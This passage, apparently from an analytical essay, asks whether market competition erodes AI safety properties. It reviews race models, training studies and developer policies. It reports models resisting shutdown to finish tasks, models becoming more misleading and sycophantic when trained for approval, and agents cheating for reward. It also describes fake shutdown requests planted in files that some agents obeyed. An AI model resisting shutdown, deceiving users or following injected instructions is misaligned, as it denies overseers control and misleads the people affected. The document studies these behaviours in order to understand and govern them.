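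A penalty above 4 is enough if the regulator catches every firm that drops the property. If it catches only half of them, the penalty has to be above 8. A lower alignment tax reduces the penalty needed. If better training methods cut the gain from dropping the property from 4 points to 1, a penalty just over 1 would be enough. Customers could have the same effect without a regulator by paying a little extra for the property.

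The firms might also restrain each other. Suppose they compete every year, and each keeps the property until the other drops it, then drops it for good. The first firm to drop it gains 4 points that year and loses 1 point in every later year. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, keeping the property is at least as good if

$$4 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \gamma \ge 0.8$$

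If the rival takes two years to notice, the firm gains 4 points in both years, and the limit rises to about 0.89. Mutual restraint therefore works best for properties that competitors can check. Anyone can test a rival's chatbot for false statements, but outsiders can't easily find out which optimisation horizon its developer trained it with.

Both firms in this example would welcome a binding agreement. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes such cases from ones in which good values are themselves a handicap. If the second firm would earn 11 when both dropped the property, it would prefer the race to mutual restraint and have no reason to sign an agreement. Carlsmith also distinguishes the difficulty of giving an AI particular values from the disadvantage of having them. Better alignment research can reduce the difficulty, but a rule against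 lying will remain a disadvantage wherever lying helps a competitor win.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far AI development teams cut safety when only the first to finish wins. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1-e$ and disaster at 0, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

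If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of $n$ teams chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, and at this level the two effects balance. The table gives the chance of disaster for $\mu = 1$, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

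| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability (%) | Each team knows its own (%) | Every team knows all of them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |

A small alignment tax corresponds to a large value of the parameter $\mu$, which means that differences in skill matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety. With two teams, maximum enmity and no information, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent at $\mu = 1$ to zero at $\mu = 2$. A property that reduces performance only a little can therefore survive a fierce race. However, the model assumes a single winner, which fits a race to build the first superintelligent system better than it fits the market for chatbots.

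*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines why labs in such a race go so fast. In its main scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A rule that held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly would lengthen this period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4 per cent.

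The figures for the race are assumptions from a published scenario. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would race that fast. The model is more useful for showing why the labs race, which is the prize for coming first. At the racing pace, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without the prize, a lab would accept a month's delay to lower the hazard by as little as 0.0075, so it would slow down. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, which protects the world much less than a common rule would.

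Restraint can also arise without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. Let $k$ be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race, $g$ the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development, and $\lambda$ the rate of disaster that racing brings. Advancing together at the pace of safety research earns the firms more than racing if

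$$\lambda > (1-g)\,k$$

If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, holding back is more profitable once the disaster rate is above 5 per cent a year. But the firms may race anyway. In this model, firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either racing or holding back can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

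Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because of timing. In a one-time race, a team that knows its rivals' capabilities also knows how much safety it can give up and still win. When firms can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge lets them notice cheating before the cheater gains much, as in the two-firm example. Developers release new models every few months, so the second case seems closer to the present market.

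In both of the 2026 models, a disaster hurts every firm. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead adapts a game from earlier work in which the unsafe company bears the risk alone. In each round, an unsafe company advances 1.5 steps and a safe one advances 1. Unsafe development earns more in every round whatever the other company does, but each unsafe round also raises the company's chance of losing all its earnings at the end of the race, which acts as a delayed and uncertain penalty.

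According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a government that wants to make an AI race safer by subsidising developers should often support the less careful one. A careful developer won't compromise much on safety to compete, so a subsidy changes its behaviour less. Making computing power cheaper for everyone improves safety only under some conditions, such as when the extra computing power improves safety more than performance.

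### Truthfulness and shutdown in the laboratory

None of these models measures what competition does to a real AI system. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested its effect on truthfulness by training two 8-billion-parameter language models to win over an audience. They told the language models to stay truthful and had them write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the language models on the winning versions and, in the runs shown below, on the audience's comments.

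| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before training (%) | Misleading messages after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The gain is the increase over an even contest with the untrained model. "Misleading" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two. In five of the six comparisons, the model trained to please its audience misled people more often. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became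 more common.

The absolute figures suggest that deception contributed little to the models' success, even though disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. Only 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama model's pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches had beaten their competitors, they would explain at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points gained. For Qwen's social media posts, the equivalent limit is 2.4 of 7.5 points. A company could therefore have removed the false messages and kept most of the advantage, unless much of it came from vaguer exaggerations such as "high-quality materials". The training seems to have eroded truthfulness mainly as a side effect of rewarding whatever the audience liked.

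The gain carried over to human participants, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people preferred the false ones.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had participants consult AI models about personal conflicts. The participants rated flattering answers as better, placed more trust in the models that gave them, and were more willing to use those models again. A developer that trains on user ratings will therefore tend to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

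Training for finished work could weaken corrigibility in a similar way, because an agent that has to complete a task may treat shutdown as an obstacle. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

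Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar but stricter test, in which a model had to let the shutdown happen immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 7 per cent of the time with the original instructions and 84 per cent with instructions that included a warning to comply. When it was also told that shutdown took precedence and how to proceed, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

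Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the test gave little evidence of a drive for self-preservation. A commenter argued instead that the models recognised that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their tasks, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. If so, more training on long tasks could strengthen the motive to finish, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because clear instructions would work for now under either one.

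Newer models resist less often, but some still do. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and had seven models continue from there. The models could check a signature to confirm a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. In 12 to 26 per cent of these failures, depending on the setting, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3, ordered to stop because its budget was running out, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

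An agent that stops too readily is also vulnerable, because an attacker can stop it. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and data that the models read during the command-line tasks, this time without the signature check.

| Model | Ignored real requests, with signature check (%) | Ignored real requests, no check (%) | Obeyed fake requests, no check (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
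| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Without the check, a developer who wants to protect customers from sabotage has a commercial reason to make an agent harder to stop. The check should weaken this incentive by letting the agent obey its operator and ignore strangers. Six of the seven models ignored fewer real requests when they had it.

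These experiments suggest that competition gives developers little reason to remove an agent's willingness to stop on request. Clear instructions and a signature check take little effort to add, and they don't make the agent less capable when nobody is trying to stop it. Neglect is more likely to erode this willingness, since a developer that rewards only finished tasks may not notice if the agent also learns to resist being stopped.

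### What companies sell

OpenAI's experience shows that market pressure can both encourage flattery and discourage it. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small number of users who tried it before the release seemed to like it, which helped get it released even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Public complaints then helped get it withdrawn.

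Competition has not stopped developers from improving factual accuracy. The leading models on AA-Omniscience now give more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than their predecessors did a year ago. Buyers can see that kind of improvement in published rankings. Flattery is harder to detect, because each user sees only their own conversations and may enjoy the compliments.

Demand for agents that work alone is clear. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying \$20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases on their own initiative, using whatever accounts the user connects. Meta sells a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had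 set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). Anthropic had already changed Claude Code's default so that users no longer have to approve each action.

The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted this trend in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives advice, which people then check and carry out, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern's economic argument is that the slowest step limits the speed of any process, so the faster an AI works, the more its owner gains by removing a human supervisor. Customers also want results more than advice.

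Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more from the same resources. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no actions, so in principle it never has to do worse. The same reasoning shows that a safety property can't raise the best achievable score. Both arguments are limited because the score may leave out the harm an agent does.

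A tool AI could also become an agent through the advice it gives. When looking for the best plan for its owner, it will consider everything the owner can use, including itself. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan may therefore be to let the AI act as an agent. An owner who followed that advice would turn the tool into an agent, even though the tool had never acted on its own.

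These arguments apply most directly to human approval, because waiting for a person is the slowest step. They apply less to myopia, because a company could use a good overseer to train an agent with a one-step horizon, then let it work unattended for hours. Sales of Dots and Muse therefore don't show that developers have rejected myopic training. Published training methods are better evidence, and most methods for long tasks do reward early actions for later results.

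Removing people can make an agent faster, but the loss of control can cause harm. Gwern cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of what can happen when software acts too quickly for people to find a fault before the losses grow. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects competitive pressure to persist.

### When a safety property helps a product sell

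A safety property could also have a negative alignment tax, meaning that the system performs better with it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* relies mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. RLHF made models less toxic and much better at following instructions, and all the leading developers adopted it. A 2022 Anthropic paper reported that RLHF improved the capabilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some capability.

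Commenters objected that RLHF rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that a model trained only to be helpful might be even more capable. On this view, users' complaints about refusals are evidence that training for harmlessness reduces capability, even though RLHF as a whole increases it. Another commenter pointed out that even if alignment research usually improves AI, building a safe superintelligent system could still be harder than building a dangerous one.

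The objection about combined effects seems right, but it matters less to a company deciding what to sell. If customers prefer the whole package to an untrained model, competition will preserve the package, but not necessarily every part of it. A rival could keep the helpfulness and drop the refusals. RLHF is also weak evidence about the three properties themselves. MONA is a closer example. In the coding experiment, it produced better solutions than ordinary training but earned less measured reward, so a developer that looked only at the reward would have chosen the agent that cheated.

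Buyers' need for reliability also gives developers a reason to keep these properties. A fast warehouse robot is worthless if it breaks most of the goods it handles, and a bank may prefer a system that sometimes declines to answer to one that invents account details. A small alignment tax can also persist because competition is seldom perfect. A company with loyal customers can keep them even if it is slightly slower than its rivals.

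Competition can even increase spending on safety if the companies that use AI pay for its mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency's cost for every unit it sells is

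$$a + \frac{b}{N^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ sets how expensive accidents are, $N$ is the effective amount of safety training data and $\beta$ measures how easily the model learns. If $\beta$ is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the combined profit of the agencies and the provider. The provider may invest too little, because it has to share the benefits of a safer model with the agencies when they negotiate its fee.

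This result is encouraging for truthfulness, because a business often suffers from its own chatbot's errors. But Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, which removes the trade-off that a positive alignment tax creates. Tsoy's analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent it. It also warns that firms delaying a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

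Liability can correct this by making companies pay for harm to others. El and Zou point out that US consumer protection law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, which could include a pitch that invents a silicone watch case. Such a law acts as the penalty in the two-firm example if somebody notices the false claim and the company expects to pay.

### Stated policies and proposed laws

Some developers have promised to put human control ahead of performance. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft openly accepts an alignment tax in the code, but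 it is too early to say whether it will still do so when a competitor's agent finishes more tasks.

AI companies now also argue publicly about human control. In November 2026, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees thought people should in many cases hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke in favour of keeping people in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). The dispute suggests that AI companies see a reputational risk in appearing to give up control. The shutdown tests are much better evidence of how readily their agents stop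 when told to.

A company can also make its promises depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements for safeguards against severe harm if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. In the two-firm example, a clause like this could discourage a rival from dropping a property, because the rival could expect to earn 9 in later years instead of 14. But it could also let one careless developer lower the standard for everyone.

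Companies can avoid that problem by agreeing on a standard. Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia did this on 29 September 2026 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police.

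The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before. Audits could still help by making labs put more effort into safety. If every lab in the model used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

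Some AI leaders have asked for help slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require. Such requests make sense in the two-firm example, where a penalty that applies to both firms raises each one's earnings from 9 to 10. Critics explain the requests less generously, saying that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from new competitors.

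*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard for the second company can make the product less safe, while a stronger and better-placed standard can improve both safety and performance. Tsoy's model, which includes competition between the businesses that use the AI, does not show this backfiring effect. Minimum standards in that model increase investment in safety, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

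*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

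That liability would give developers a direct financial reason to build agents that stop when told to, since an agent that stops early usually does less damage. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would address the race itself. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is how long the whole race lasts in Gan's main scenario.
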